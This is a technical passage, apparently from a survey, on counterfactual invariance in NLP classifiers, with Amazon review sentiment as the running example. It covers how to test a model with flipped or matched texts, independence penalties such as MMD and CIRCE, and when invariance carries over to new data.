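For the eight Reddit answers, the double-rewrite differences run from −0.009 to +0.010. Some of these may be real effects of length on particular answers, and some may come from the words GPT-4o happened to choose. We can't separate the two with RATE, because its errors cancel only in expectation. GPT-4o words each rewrite separately, and its word choices will seldom change both scores for a text by the same amount.

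Averaging absolute changes can make a model seem to depend on sentiment when it doesn't. Suppose a model ignores sentiment, but the wording of each rewrite independently raises or lowers its score by 0.05 with equal probability. The two rewrites of a review then receive the same score half of the time and differ by 0.1 the rest of the time. The mean signed change tends to zero, which is correct, but the mean absolute change tends to 0.05.

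RATE can also miss a dependence. For the model that treats boots and sandals in opposite ways, RATE would correctly estimate an average effect of zero, even though the model violates invariance on every pair. Running RATE separately on boots and on sandals would reveal the two effects, but the tester has to think of splitting them first.

### Matching real texts

Matching a review with a similar real one avoids rewriting errors. Gat, Calderon and colleagues compared matching with rewriting on CEBaB's restaurant reviews in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (2023). To estimate how better service would change a predicted star rating, they either had a language model rewrite the review or looked for a similar one among real reviews that praised the service.

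The search relies on embeddings. The researchers used ChatGPT to produce training rewrites, some changing the right aspect and others a wrong one. They then trained an encoder to place a review close to its correct rewrites and to real reviews with the same opinions on the other aspects, and far from the rest. After training, the search needs no rewriting and can be up to 1,000 times faster than generating a new text.

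They measured error as the distance between each estimated effect and the effect of CEBaB's human edit, and averaged it over five models and three distance measures. They also tried averaging the effects from ten rewrites or ten matches.

| Source of the second text | Error with one text | Error with ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
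| ChatGPT, shown none | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Best matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random review with the desired opinion | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting was clearly more accurate than matching, and the best match was closer in accuracy to a random review than to a rewrite. The quality of a match depends heavily on the pool of reviews available. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the pool, the error of their matching method fell to 0.09. A shoe shop with thousands of reviews of the same boot could therefore expect better matches than one with ten, but few of those reviews will be positive and also report that the sole fell off within a week.

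The comparison also favours rewriting because it uses human edits as the ground truth. The human editor and the language model both keep most of the original review's details, while a matched review describes a different meal.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, obtained the opposite ranking with a different standard. They specified a causal model for each of three tasks, such as screening job applications, and had a language model write each text from the resulting attributes, a template and a persona. To make a counterfactual pair, they changed one attribute, updated any others that depend on it, and had the language model generate the text again with all the random inputs held fixed. The second text is an exact counterfactual under this artificial process, so no editor has to approximate it.

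On these texts, matching with embeddings from a model trained on the same dataset did best overall, ahead of generated counterfactuals. One possible reason is that a minimal edit changes only the named attribute, while Toker and colleagues also let the attribute's consequences change. Their texts are synthetic, and they found that even the best methods left substantial room for improvement. For a sentiment test, the choice between matching and editing may depend on whether the tester wants X(negative) as the customer would have written it or the smallest edit that changes the verdict.

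### Other ways to allow for rewriting errors

Double rewriting relies on errors that cancel. Another approach measures the unwanted differences between texts and adjusts for them statistically. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) divides a text into the part that carries the attribute and the rest, and shows that approximating the rest poorly biases the estimated effect. Its sensitivity measures assess whether the approximation captures the rest of the text faithfully and whether texts with and without the attribute still overlap on it.

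These requirements conflict. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, use embeddings to describe the rest of the text. A detailed embedding also records the attribute, so it completely separates positive reviews from negative ones and leaves no comparable texts. A crude embedding leaves comparable texts but misses differences that matter. They therefore estimate the part of the embedding that the attribute predicts, remove it, and adjust for the rest. In simulations with known effects, this came much closer to the truth than adjusting for the full embedding. With sentiment, removing everything that the verdict predicts could also remove the reported defects that a tester wants to hold fixed.

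*VoirDire* (2026), which calibrates language models that act as judges, puts a limit on the damage instead. It uses rewritten pairs to find the directions in which a nuisance attribute moves the judges' scores. The calculation averages squares and products of the score differences, so opposite errors don't cancel as they do in a signed mean. Its model of a faulty rewrite has two error terms, one for accidental changes to the quality that the judge should assess and one for other unintended changes. If these errors are small enough, the gap between the estimated directions and the true ones is at most

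2ρ / λ

where ρ bounds the total rewriting error and λ measures the strength of the real nuisance signal. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the judges barely react to the attribute, which is when a tester most needs to distinguish a small effect from none.

To separate an edit's effect from the effect of rewording, Yang and colleagues calculate the fraction of tokens that the edit changed in each text and have a language model paraphrase the original while changing about the same fraction. They then test whether the targeted edit moves the output further than the paraphrase does. This comparison works for unsigned measures, where RATE's cancellation fails, but the result is still an average over many texts.

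The paraphrases used for comparison need to change about as much of the text as the edit being tested. When paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens in medical case descriptions, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer on whether the patient could manage at home in 6% of cases, and when they changed 60% of the tokens, this rose to 14%. A mismatch in size would therefore make a short edit look harmless next to a heavy paraphrase, or make a heavy edit look like evidence of bias next to a light one.

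The researchers used this baseline to recheck a study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Of 120 statistical tests, five remained significant, none of them involving gender. All five involved the smaller of two models and an edit that added exclamations and words such as "really". The method can detect strong effects. When the question was whether the patient is male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers. But with only 100 case descriptions, it could have missed weak effects, and a paraphrase that accidentally alters the meaning makes the baseline too high. Yang and colleagues therefore conclude from a null result only that they could not distinguish an effect from that of rewording.

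That problem is probably worse for sentiment flips than for gender swaps. Changing a patient's gender takes a few words, but a fair baseline for the language-model rewrite of the boot review would have to reword about two-thirds of the text while preserving the customer's opinion and every reported fact.

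## Training a model to pass without flipped examples

Training on flipped pairs could teach a model to ignore sentiment, but good flips are scarce. Veitch and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need them. They worked out how an invariant model's predictions must look across thousands of ordinary reviews, and they penalise a model during training if its predictions look different. The method requires the text, the label and a value of Z for every training review, though a proxy such as the star rating can stand in for Z. The finished model takes only the text as input.

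### What an invariant model must show in ordinary data

The required pattern is an independence signature, and it depends on how the data arose. Theorem 3.2 covers three cases. If f is counterfactually invariant to Z, then:

1. when the data are anti-causal, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y
2. when the text influences the label, and confounding may link Y and Z but selection does not, f(X) ⊥ Z
3. when the text influences the label, selection may link Y and Z but confounding does not, and the association is purely spurious, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

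The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and "| Y" means "among texts with the same label".

By Lemma 3.1, an invariant model's prediction depends only on X_Z^⊥, the part of the text that Z does not affect. To finish the proof, we check whether that part is associated with Z by applying a standard rule called d-separation to the graph. An association passes along a chain of arrows, or outwards from a common cause, unless we hold the middle variable fixed. Where two arrows point into the same variable, no association passes through it unless we hold that variable, or something it influences, fixed.

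In the second case, helpfulness votes with confounding, the part of the review that sentiment doesn't affect has an arrow into the votes and no other connection. Any route from it to sentiment therefore goes through the votes, where two arrows meet. This closes the route, so f(X) ⊥ Z.

Comparing only reviews with the same votes would open that route. Suppose a site's book reviews are all positive, its clothing reviews are all negative, and half of each are detailed. Book buyers mark every review as helpful, while clothing shoppers mark only the detailed ones. A model that ignores sentiment and predicts "helpful" only for detailed reviews will predict it for 50% of positive reviews and 50% of negative ones, as the theorem requires. Among the reviews that readers marked as helpful, though, it will predict "helpful" for 50% of the positive ones and 100% of the negative ones.

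In the anti-causal case, suppose the model predicts whether a product has the tag "Clothing". The tag affects the part of the text that sentiment does not, and confounding or selection links the tag to sentiment. Holding the tag fixed closes this route between that part of the text and sentiment. The only other route goes through the shared part of the text, where arrows from the tag and from sentiment meet, and it stays closed because that part is not held fixed. The prediction is therefore independent of sentiment given the tag, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

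The third case combines features of the other two. For example, a site might delete negative reviews unless readers found them helpful. Arrows from votes and from sentiment then meet in the variable that records whether a review survived. Since every review in the dataset survived, that variable is fixed and the route through it is open. Holding the votes fixed closes this route but opens another through the shared part of the text, because the shared part and the unaffected part both have arrows into the votes. Assuming a purely spurious association removes this second route.

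Theorem 3.2 gives no signature for causal-direction data that has selection along with either confounding or a useful shared part. A real review site could easily have all three.

### The same conditions in research on fairness

When Z is a person's race or sex, the condition f(X) ⊥ Z is called demographic parity, and f(X) ⊥ Z | Y is called equalized odds. Under demographic parity, a bank's model approves the same share of applicants in each group. Under equalized odds, it approves the same share of each group among applicants who would repay, and likewise among those who would not. Counterfactual invariance corresponds to counterfactual fairness, so by the theorem, a counterfactually fair model must satisfy one condition or the other, depending on the causal structure. Veitch and colleagues suggest that an analyst could start from counterfactual fairness and use the causal structure to choose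 between the two conditions, but they leave open whether that is ethically sound.

Anthis and Veitch add a third condition, calibration, written Y ⊥ Z | f(X). It requires the outcome to be equally common in each group among people who received the same prediction. They match each condition to a way in which data can become biased:

| Source of the bias | Example | Matching condition |
|---|---|---|
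| Measurement error | Race affects whether a crime is reported and prosecuted, but not whether a person commits it | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | Patients with a disease, and richer patients, are more likely to have lab tests on file | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the predictors | A bank has data only on people who chose it, and that choice depends on their finances and their group | Calibration |

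Helpfulness votes might fit the first row if a cheerful tone makes readers quicker to click "helpful" without making the review more useful to them.

Anthis and Veitch also argue that in each of these settings the condition is equivalent to counterfactual fairness, so a simple group statistic could test for it. This claim is stronger than Theorem 3.2 and requires faithfulness, the assumption that no causal effects cancel out exactly.

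### From a condition to a penalty

To penalise a model for breaking a condition, a developer needs a number for how far apart two sets of predictions are. Veitch and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between probability distributions. Let u and u′ be independent draws from a distribution P, and v and v′ independent draws from Q. Then

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(u, u′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2E[k(u, v)]

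where k is a measure of similarity called a kernel. The Gaussian kernel, which they chose, is 1 for identical values and approaches 0 as the values move apart. The formula compares similarity within each group with similarity between the groups, and with this kernel it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. If a model gives every positive review a score of 0.6, but gives half of the negative reviews 0.2 and the other half 1.0, the averages are equal and the MMD is still above zero.

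For a binary label and a binary nuisance variable, the penalties are

marginal = MMD(P(f(X) | Z=0), P(f(X) | Z=1))

conditional = MMD(P(f(X) | Z=0, Y=0), P(f(X) | Z=1, Y=0)) + MMD(P(f(X) | Z=0, Y=1), P(f(X) | Z=1, Y=1))

The marginal penalty compares positive reviews with negative ones. The conditional penalty makes the same comparison twice, once for each label. Training then minimises

CrossEntropy + λ · Regularizer

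where cross-entropy is the usual measure of prediction error, the regularizer is one of the two penalties, and λ sets its weight. Veitch and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 128 and computed the penalty afresh on each batch of 1,024 texts. They note that other ways of enforcing independence would also do, such as training a second network to guess Z from the predictions.

A model that gives every text the same prediction has a penalty of zero, so training can produce such a model if λ is too large. This happened in one experiment on natural language inference, where the most heavily penalised models returned the same label for every pair of sentences.

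The choice of kernel also affects what the penalty measures. Veitch and colleagues applied their kernel to the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, with a bandwidth of 10. Under the usual formula, exp(−(u − v)²/2σ²) with σ = 10, two values that differ by 2 have a similarity of 0.98. With such a wide kernel, the penalty responds mainly to differences between the groups' averages and only weakly to differences in spread.

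### Why the penalty must fit the causal structure

A useful model can rarely satisfy both conditions. In the clothing-tag data, 70% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones are about products tagged "Clothing". Suppose a model identifies every product correctly from words such as "sleeves" and makes no use of sentiment. This model is accurate and invariant, but it predicts "Clothing" at those same rates for negative and positive reviews. Its marginal penalty is therefore large, although its conditional penalty is zero.

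Under the marginal penalty, this model can bring the 70% and 30% rates closer together in two ways. It can rely less on the product, which lowers accuracy. Or it can predict "Clothing" slightly more often for positive reviews, and slightly less often for negative ones, than it would from the product alone. The second way makes the model depend on sentiment, which it had ignored before.

On the site with books and clothing, the conditional penalty is the one that would penalize the invariant model. The developer therefore has to know, before training, whether the text led to the label or the label led to the text, and whether any remaining association comes from confounding or selection. As earlier sections showed, the developer often cannot determine this from the data alone.

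### Results on Amazon reviews

Veitch and colleagues trained BERT with each penalty at many strengths and then stress-tested the models on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery.

The experiment with planted markers used 13,315 training texts. The label was the star rating, and Z was the meaningless suffix on common words. The data are anti-causal, because customers write a review to explain their rating, so the conditional penalty matches them. This penalty reduced the prediction change rate to 1.4% and had little effect on accuracy on data like the training set. The lowest rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8%. Strong marginal penalties could also make the predicted probabilities stable, but only at very low accuracy.

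The exact pairs make this the cleanest evidence in the paper, but a fixed string is also much easier to ignore than sentiment.

For the natural reviews, which are closer to the real problem, Z was the star rating, with one or two stars counted as negative and four or five as positive. One group of models was trained on 58,393 texts to predict helpfulness, and another on 157,616 texts to predict the clothing tag. To test them, the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives and measured the mean absolute change in the predicted probability.

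| Task | Structure | Matching penalty | Effect of the matching penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness votes | Causal, confounded | Marginal | Less sensitive to swaps |
| Clothing tag | Anti-causal, selected | Conditional | Less sensitive to swaps |

On the clothing tag, the marginal penalty made the models more sensitive to swapped adjectives than they were without a penalty. Veitch and colleagues call this effect strange and don't explain it, but the counterweight described above would produce it.

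These results cover only part of the definition of invariance. The star rating reflects everything a customer felt, so the penalty can discourage a model from using any clue to sentiment, but the swaps check only the adjectives on two lists. A model could stop reacting to "great" and "awful" but still react to "The sole came off in a week", and this test would not show it.

### A model can satisfy the condition and fail on every pair

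Theorem 3.2 shows that an invariant model must have the signature, but a model with the signature need not be invariant. Veitch and colleagues give two reasons. First, the signature concerns distributions, while invariance concerns individual texts. Second, predictions can be independent of Z in the data even though Z affects them, for example if some values of Z never occur in training or if the graph omits a common cause of Z and the text.

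The model from the previous section that treats boots and sandals in opposite ways illustrates the first reason. Suppose it scores positive boot reviews 0.4 and negative ones 0.6, and does the reverse for sandals. If the four combinations of product and sentiment are equally common, the marginal penalty is zero, even though every flip changes the predicted label.

Fawkes and Evans worked out how wide this gap can be, using two binary variables. Read one as sentiment and the other as the model's prediction. Each review then belongs to one of four types: the prediction is "unhelpful" under either sentiment, "helpful" under either, "helpful" only if the review is positive, or "helpful" only if it is negative. Suppose the model calls a fraction p of reviews unhelpful, and that this fraction is the same for positive and negative reviews, so the independence holds. If s is the share of reviews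 that are "unhelpful" under either sentiment, the other shares follow:

- "helpful" under either sentiment: 1 − 2p + s
- "helpful" only if positive: p − s
- "helpful" only if negative: p − s

The chance that the two members of a pair receive the same prediction is the sum of the first two types, 1 − 2p + 2s. Ordinary data reveal p but not s. At p = 1/2, s can be anything from 0 to 1/2, so the chance of agreement can be anything from 0 to 1:

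| Type of review | s = 0 | s = 1/4 | s = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unhelpful" under either sentiment | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| "Helpful" under either sentiment | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| "Helpful" only if positive | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| "Helpful" only if negative | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| **Pairs that agree** | **0%** | **50%** | **100%** |

In all three columns, an analyst would see the model call half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews helpful. From this example, Fawkes and Evans derive the general result that no set of independences implies any bound on how often the predictions for a pair agree.

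Knowing p as well can help when the model's predictions are lopsided. The same formulas imply that the chance of agreement is at least |1 − 2p|, so a model that calls 90% of reviews unhelpful, regardless of sentiment, must give both reviews the same prediction in at least 80% of pairs. This lower bound is zero at p = 1/2, and Veitch and colleagues balanced their Amazon data so that each label applied to half of the reviews.

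Fawkes and Evans also show that, among discrete causal models that satisfy the independences, the fully invariant ones have measure zero. In the example, exactly one value of s gives 100% agreement. They conclude that an analyst should not infer invariance from independence alone.

The measure-zero result is about perfect invariance, so it is less discouraging for a developer who can accept approximate invariance. At p = 1/2, agreement on at least 95% of pairs requires s to lie between 0.475 and 0.5, a small but not negligible part of the range. Training also doesn't pick s at random. It may be easier for BERT to learn to ignore a marker than to balance the marker's effects across different kinds of review, which would explain the low rates in the 2021 experiments. But the clothing-tag models became more sensitive to sentiment under the marginal penalty, so a penalty doesn't always lead a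 model to drop the nuisance variable. A developer who trains this way still needs a stress test with pairs, even if the pairs are imperfect.

### When only a constant model is invariant

Fawkes and Evans also prove that, in almost every discrete causal model, a function is invariant to Z only if it uses nothing that Z influences. If Z influences every input, the only invariant functions are constants, so an invariant helpfulness model would have to give every review the same score.

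The earlier example with four possible reviews shows why. If a flip only ever turns "Great shoes!" into "Bad shoes!" and "Great boots!" into "Bad boots!", an invariant model may treat shoes and boots differently. But suppose there is a tiny chance that a customer who wrote "Great shoes!" would have written "Bad boots!" in a worse mood. The model must then give the same prediction to those two reviews, and so to all four. Most discrete causal models give every such flip a nonzero probability. The exceptions, including the example in which a flip always adds exactly two words, need probabilities of exactly zero.

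Fawkes and Evans prove this only for discrete variables and leave open how far it extends to other models. For reviews, what holds in "almost every model" may also be a poor guide to what is plausible. A tester who says that a change of mood would not turn a customer's shoes into boots is reasonably asserting one of those exact zeros. Other links are harder to rule out. The same customer, if unhappy, might have mentioned the delivery, left out their shoe size or written nothing about the colour, and each possibility removes something that a strictly invariant model could otherwise use.

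A shopping site can tolerate rare exceptions, so the result is more informative about how strict Definition 1.1 is than about whether training can reduce a model's dependence on sentiment.

### What would make the reverse inference valid

Researchers disagree about whether independence is enough. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that any algorithm with demographic parity needs only a trivial modification to be counterfactually fair. Silva (2024) rejects this claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, with a counterexample that also applies to review length.

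Suppose a model scores each review by taking its length, subtracting the average length of reviews with the same sentiment, and dividing by the standard deviation of those lengths. If lengths follow a normal distribution, these scores have the same distribution for praise and for complaints, so the predictions are independent of sentiment. Whether a given customer would have received the same score with the other sentiment depends on ρ, the correlation between the length a customer would write when pleased and the length they would write when displeased. For a customer with a score of x, the score under the other sentiment has mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ². If ρ = 1, the two scores are equal. If ρ = 0.5, a customer whose complaint is one standard deviation longer than the average complaint would, on average, have written praise only half a standard deviation longer than the average praise.

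No dataset contains both review lengths for one customer, so ρ can't be estimated from data. An analyst can instead assume that sentiment changes every customer's review length by the same amount, which forces ρ to equal 1. Silva points out that no experiment could distinguish this assumption from one in which the change varies between customers. In Silva's view, any claim to have reduced counterfactual fairness to a pure statistic relies on a hidden assumption of this kind.

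Anthis and Veitch's equivalence assumes faithfulness, meaning that effects never cancel exactly. Under this assumption, predictions that are independent of Z cannot be affected by Z. The assumption is reasonable for a natural process, where an exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but less so for a model trained with a penalty. Such a model can reduce the penalty by making the groups match in any way, including cancellation. Silva compares enforcing independence in this way to creating an unfaithful distribution.

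In *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022) looked for explicit conditions under which an independence guarantees invariance. They use a weaker definition of invariance than Veitch and colleagues, requiring only that counterfactual predictions have the same distribution among cases with the same observed traits. Their theorem assumes a known causal graph and a set S of observed variables that accounts for confounding. It also assumes injectivity, which means that once a variable's observed causes are known, its value reveals the hidden factors behind it. The length of a complaint would then determine how long the same customer's praise would have been. In the paper's final version, Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2024) note that many common causal models satisfy injectivity, including those that add noise to a fixed effect. The assumption is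 hard to defend for a whole review, since many different moods and experiences could have led to the same few sentences.

### Penalties for more complicated variables

Veitch and colleagues wrote their penalties for binary variables. Quinzan and colleagues replaced the MMD with the Hilbert-Schmidt Conditional Independence Criterion (HSCIC), which also handles continuous variables and several nuisance variables at once. The objective becomes

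L + γ · HSCIC(Ŷ, A ∪ W | S)

where L is the prediction error, Ŷ the prediction, A the nuisance variables and W the observed traits that define comparable cases. HSCIC is zero exactly when Ŷ is independent of A and W given S. On the two causal structures from the 2021 paper, the method performed about as well as the original penalties, even where confounding broke the theorem's assumptions.

Quinzan and colleagues also explain how to choose the weight γ; λ poses the same problem. No dataset can determine the right value, because the choice involves trading accuracy for invariance, and ordinary data don't show how much invariance a given weight produces. They advise first training a model without the penalty and recording its accuracy. The developer then decides how much accuracy to give up and searches for the largest γ that stays within that limit. To measure the resulting invariance, Quinzan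 and colleagues had to use synthetic or partly synthetic data, where they could compute the counterfactuals.

Conditional penalties split each training batch by the value of Y, which can leave too few reviews in each group to compare. A batch of 1,024 clothing-tag reviews, balanced between positive and negative, contains about 154 positive reviews of clothing and 358 negative ones, which is enough for a comparison. With ten ratings and twenty film genres, there would be about five reviews per combination, and with a continuous label, hardly any two reviews would share a value. In *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022) set out to fix this problem.

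Their penalty, CIRCE, does the difficult part, a regression that predicts Z from Y, only once, before training. HSCIC needs three regressions and repeats two of them on every batch. CIRCE keeps the residual from its regression, which is the part of Z that Y doesn't predict. Suppose 20% of five-star film reviews are about horror films. A five-star horror review then has a residual of 0.8, and any other five-star review has −0.2. During training, CIRCE expands the residuals and the model's internal representation of the text into a rich set of features, and penalizes the model if the two are correlated. The expansion lets it detect non-linear relationships too. With rich enough features, the penalty is zero exactly when the representation is independent of Z given Y.

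Pogodin and colleagues found that CIRCE and HSCIC both removed nearly all dependence on Z on simple synthetic data, with similar increases in prediction error. With a 20-dimensional label, HSCIC failed completely while CIRCE still worked. CIRCE also did best on two sets of images, but Pogodin and colleagues didn't test it on text. It enforces only independence given Y, so it suits the clothing tag but not helpfulness votes with confounding.

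### Learning which condition fits

All these methods need someone to specify the causal structure first. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to learn it during training. Their method, SaCRL, uses data from several environments, such as hospitals or websites. With E for the environment and φ(X) for the model's representation of the input, it considers three conditions:

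- φ(X) ⊥ E | Y, for anti-causal data
- Y ⊥ E | φ(X), for one kind of confounding in the causal direction
- φ(X) ⊥ E, for another kind

SaCRL relies on the idea that a model can satisfy the right condition and still predict well, whereas satisfying a wrong one means throwing away useful information. It measures how badly the model violates each condition, V₁ to V₃, and gives condition k the weight

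α_k = exp(−βV_k) / Σⱼ exp(−βVⱼ)

The total penalty uses these weights, so the condition that the model comes closest to satisfying counts most. With violations of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30 and β = 10, the weights are 66%, 30% and 4%. At β = 50, the first condition's weight rises to 98%. Training starts with a small β and raises it gradually because early estimates of the violations are noisy. When Behnam and Wang made the method commit to the best condition from the start, it found the right structure in 79.5% of runs instead of 89%.

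On synthetic data with 5,000 examples, SaCRL chose the right structure at least 95% of the time. On data simulated from published causal networks, it did so in 75% to 95% of runs.

SaCRL's results on images are less convincing. One task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour predicted the answer in training but was right only 10% of the time in the test. SaCRL scored 45.2%, compared with 27.2% for ordinary training and 10.3% for CIRCE. Guessing would score about 50%, so even the best model seems to have kept using colour. Behnam and Wang also chose the penalty's weight by accuracy on the test environment, which a developer would not normally have. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the method selected different structures depending on which style they left out of training. Their significance test rejected all three conditions each time, so they describe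 the selected structure as the closest fit, not the true one.

Behnam and Wang did not test on text. For a sentiment test, SaCRL also replaces one requirement with another, because it needs data from several environments (at least three for reliable results). It makes the model stable across those environments instead of across values of Z, and Veitch and colleagues had warned against treating the two kinds of stability as the same. If Z is sentiment and E is the website a review came from, a model can be stable across websites and still give every complaint a lower score, as long as readers on all the websites do the same.

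## What a pass says about accuracy on new data

Developers hope that a model whose predictions don't depend on sentiment will be more accurate on a site where sentiment and votes are related differently. A pass in a paired test is not in itself evidence of accuracy, but Veitch and colleagues worked out when that hope is justified.

### When the best invariant model stays the best

They call two datasets causally compatible if both follow the same causal graph and have the same share of each label, so that the datasets differ only in confounding or selection. A site where 20% of reviews are about books can be compatible with one where 60% are, and a collection of films with at least 100 reviews can be compatible with a collection of all films. Two sites are not compatible if the same kind of reader values detail on one and dislikes it on the other.

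The proportion of each label has to match because changing it alters accuracy even without any spurious association. A model that recognises 90% of helpful reviews and 60% of unhelpful ones is right 75% of the time if half the reviews are helpful, and 84% of the time if four-fifths are.

Now take all the counterfactually invariant models and pick the one with the lowest expected error on the training data, measured by squared error or cross-entropy. According to Theorem 4.2, this model also has the lowest expected error of all invariant models on any causally compatible dataset, if one of these conditions holds:

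1. The data are anti-causal.
2. The text influences the label, there is no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
3. The text influences the label, there is no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the confounder and the unaffected part of the text make separate contributions to the label that add up.

A developer can then choose the model without any data from the new site.

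The proof starts from the fact that an invariant model can use only X_Z^⊥, the part of the text that Z does not affect (Lemma 3.1). The best prediction from that part is E[Y | X_Z^⊥], the average label among texts that share it. The remaining step is to show that this average is the same in both datasets.

With anti-causal data, Bayes' rule gives the average from the share of each label and the frequency of each kind of unaffected text within a label. The shares match by definition. The frequencies match because only the label connects the unaffected part to the confounder or the selection rule. Suppose half of all products have the "Clothing" tag, and the word "sleeves" appears in 60% of reviews of those products and 10% of other reviews. A review with "sleeves" is then about clothing with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86%, however strongly the tag is associated with complaints. The same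 argument applies under the second condition.

The third condition assumes that

Y = g(X_Z^⊥) + g̃(U) + ξ

where U is the confounder and ξ is noise that averages zero for every value of X_Z^⊥. For example, book buyers might be ten percentage points more likely than clothing shoppers to click "helpful" on any review. Changing the share of book buyers would shift the average label by the same amount for every kind of text. But compatible datasets have the same overall share of helpful reviews, so that shift must be zero.

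Without this assumption, the best invariant model can change completely between compatible sites. Suppose clothing shoppers find 90% of detailed reviews helpful and 10% of brief ones, while the reverse is true for book buyers, who dislike spoilers. Half the reviews of each product type are detailed. On a site with 80% clothing reviews and 20% book reviews, readers find 74% of detailed reviews helpful and 26% of brief ones. On a site with 80% book reviews and 20% clothing reviews, these figures swap. The sites are compatible because half of all reviews are helpful on both, but the best invariant model for the first site is wrong 74% of the time on the second.

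For a yes-or-no label, the proof also implies that under any of the three conditions, an invariant model has the same accuracy on all compatible datasets. But a model can have stable accuracy without being invariant. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that with anti-causal data, accuracy is stable if predictions are independent of Z among texts with the same label. A model that reacts to sentiment in opposite ways for boots and sandals can meet this condition. Its accuracy would stay the same when the association between sentiment and the label changed, even though it failed on every pair.

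### When invariance costs accuracy everywhere

Theorem 4.2 compares invariant models only with one another, while Theorem 4.4 compares the best of them with all other models, judging each by its worst result on any compatible dataset. In general, the best invariant model is not the best by this measure.

The paper's counterexample uses a text reduced to a single yes-or-no feature, X = AND(Y, Z). To make it concrete, let Y be whether a film is good and Z whether it is a horror film, and suppose reviewers write "terrifying" only about good horror films. If Y and Z are independent fair coins, the four kinds of film are equally common:

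| Film | "Terrifying" appears | Always guess "good" | Guess "good" only if "terrifying" appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good horror film | Yes | Right | Right |
| Good film of another genre | No | Right | Wrong |
| Bad horror film | No | Wrong | Right |
| Bad film of another genre | No | Wrong | Right |
| **Accuracy** | | **1/2** | **3/4** |

Changing the genre of a good horror film removes "terrifying" from its review. An invariant model must therefore make the same prediction with and without the word, so it can only make a constant guess. On any compatible dataset, the rule that uses the word has an accuracy of one half plus the share of good horror films, so it never does worse than the constant guess.

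The best invariant model also has the best worst-case performance if the conditions of Theorem 4.2 hold, the association is purely spurious, and every value of Z occurs with more than one label. For any model that relies on Z, the proof constructs a dataset on which that reliance hurts. It finds the combinations of Z and label for which the reliance helps, then selects examples with the same Z and a different label.

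How much accuracy a model loses by being invariant therefore depends on how often associations are purely spurious. Sun and colleagues think pure spuriousness is more plausible in long texts, where Y and Z can leave separate traces, than in very short ones. They also note that balancing the training data works well on standard benchmarks, which suggests that pure spuriousness is common there. Joshi, Pan and He's work on negation and word overlap suggests that some associations are not purely spurious, since changing those features often changes the correct answer. The example of enthusiastic customers writing longer reviews is also unfavourable to invariance, since readers on a new site may value detail just as much.

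### Tests on reviews and sentence pairs

To test the theory, Veitch and colleagues varied the strength of the association between sentiment and the label in their Amazon reviews. They used a single number,

γ = P(Y=1 | Z=1) = P(Y=0 | Z=0)

and trained every model at γ = 0.3. Each test set had equal numbers of both labels, so that only the association changed. This is the experiment in which the unpenalised helpfulness model fell below chance, at γ = 0.8.

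Models trained with the penalty that matched the causal structure lost much less accuracy as γ rose, but they were somewhat less accurate at γ = 0.3, where sentiment helps predict the label. A developer who compared the models only on held-out reviews from the original site would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

The experiment changed only the association that the penalties target. The reviews came from the same shop and product category, so the results don't show how the models would handle new slang or a different kind of customer. The helpfulness data may not meet the third condition of Theorem 4.2, since nothing ensures that the different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews add the same amount to every review's chance of counting as helpful. The good result on this data is evidence that the method can work outside the cases the theorem covers.

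In another experiment, Veitch and colleagues used an association they had not created, between negation words and the label "contradiction" in MNLI. They set Z to whether the second sentence contains a negation word, and treated the data as anti-causal because people had written the second sentences to fit a label they were given. They measured accuracy on the worst of the six groups formed by the three labels and two values of Z. A model that predicts "contradiction" whenever "not" appears can have high average accuracy but fail on negated sentences that don't contradict the first sentence.

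The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and slightly lowered overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty gave no improvement over ordinary training. Under the conditional penalty, a model can still use "not", provided that its predictions for sentence pairs with the same label are distributed alike with and without negation.

### Keeping the nuisance variable and adapting to the new data

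Sun and colleagues, including D'Amour from the 2021 paper, argue that discarding Z can waste information. Doctors interpret a positive test partly by how common the disease is among similar patients. Similarly, if complaints on a new site are mostly about clothing, sentiment helps to identify the product when the text is vague. But a model can make errors if it applies the old site's association between sentiment and product to the new site.

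Their method, test-time label-shift adaptation, assumes that the mix of Y and Z can change between sites but that texts with the same Y and Z look alike everywhere. It has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the old site to predict Y and Z together, and adjust its probabilities so that they match observed frequencies.
2. Estimate the new site's mix from unlabelled texts. Starting from the old mix, compute the probability of each combination of Y and Z for every text, average these over all the texts to get a new mix, and repeat until it settles.
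3. Reweight the classifier's probabilities by the new mix, then add up over the values of Z.

With s for the old site and t for the new one, the reweighting is

p_t(y, z | x) ∝ p_s(y, z | x) · p_t(y, z) / p_s(y, z)

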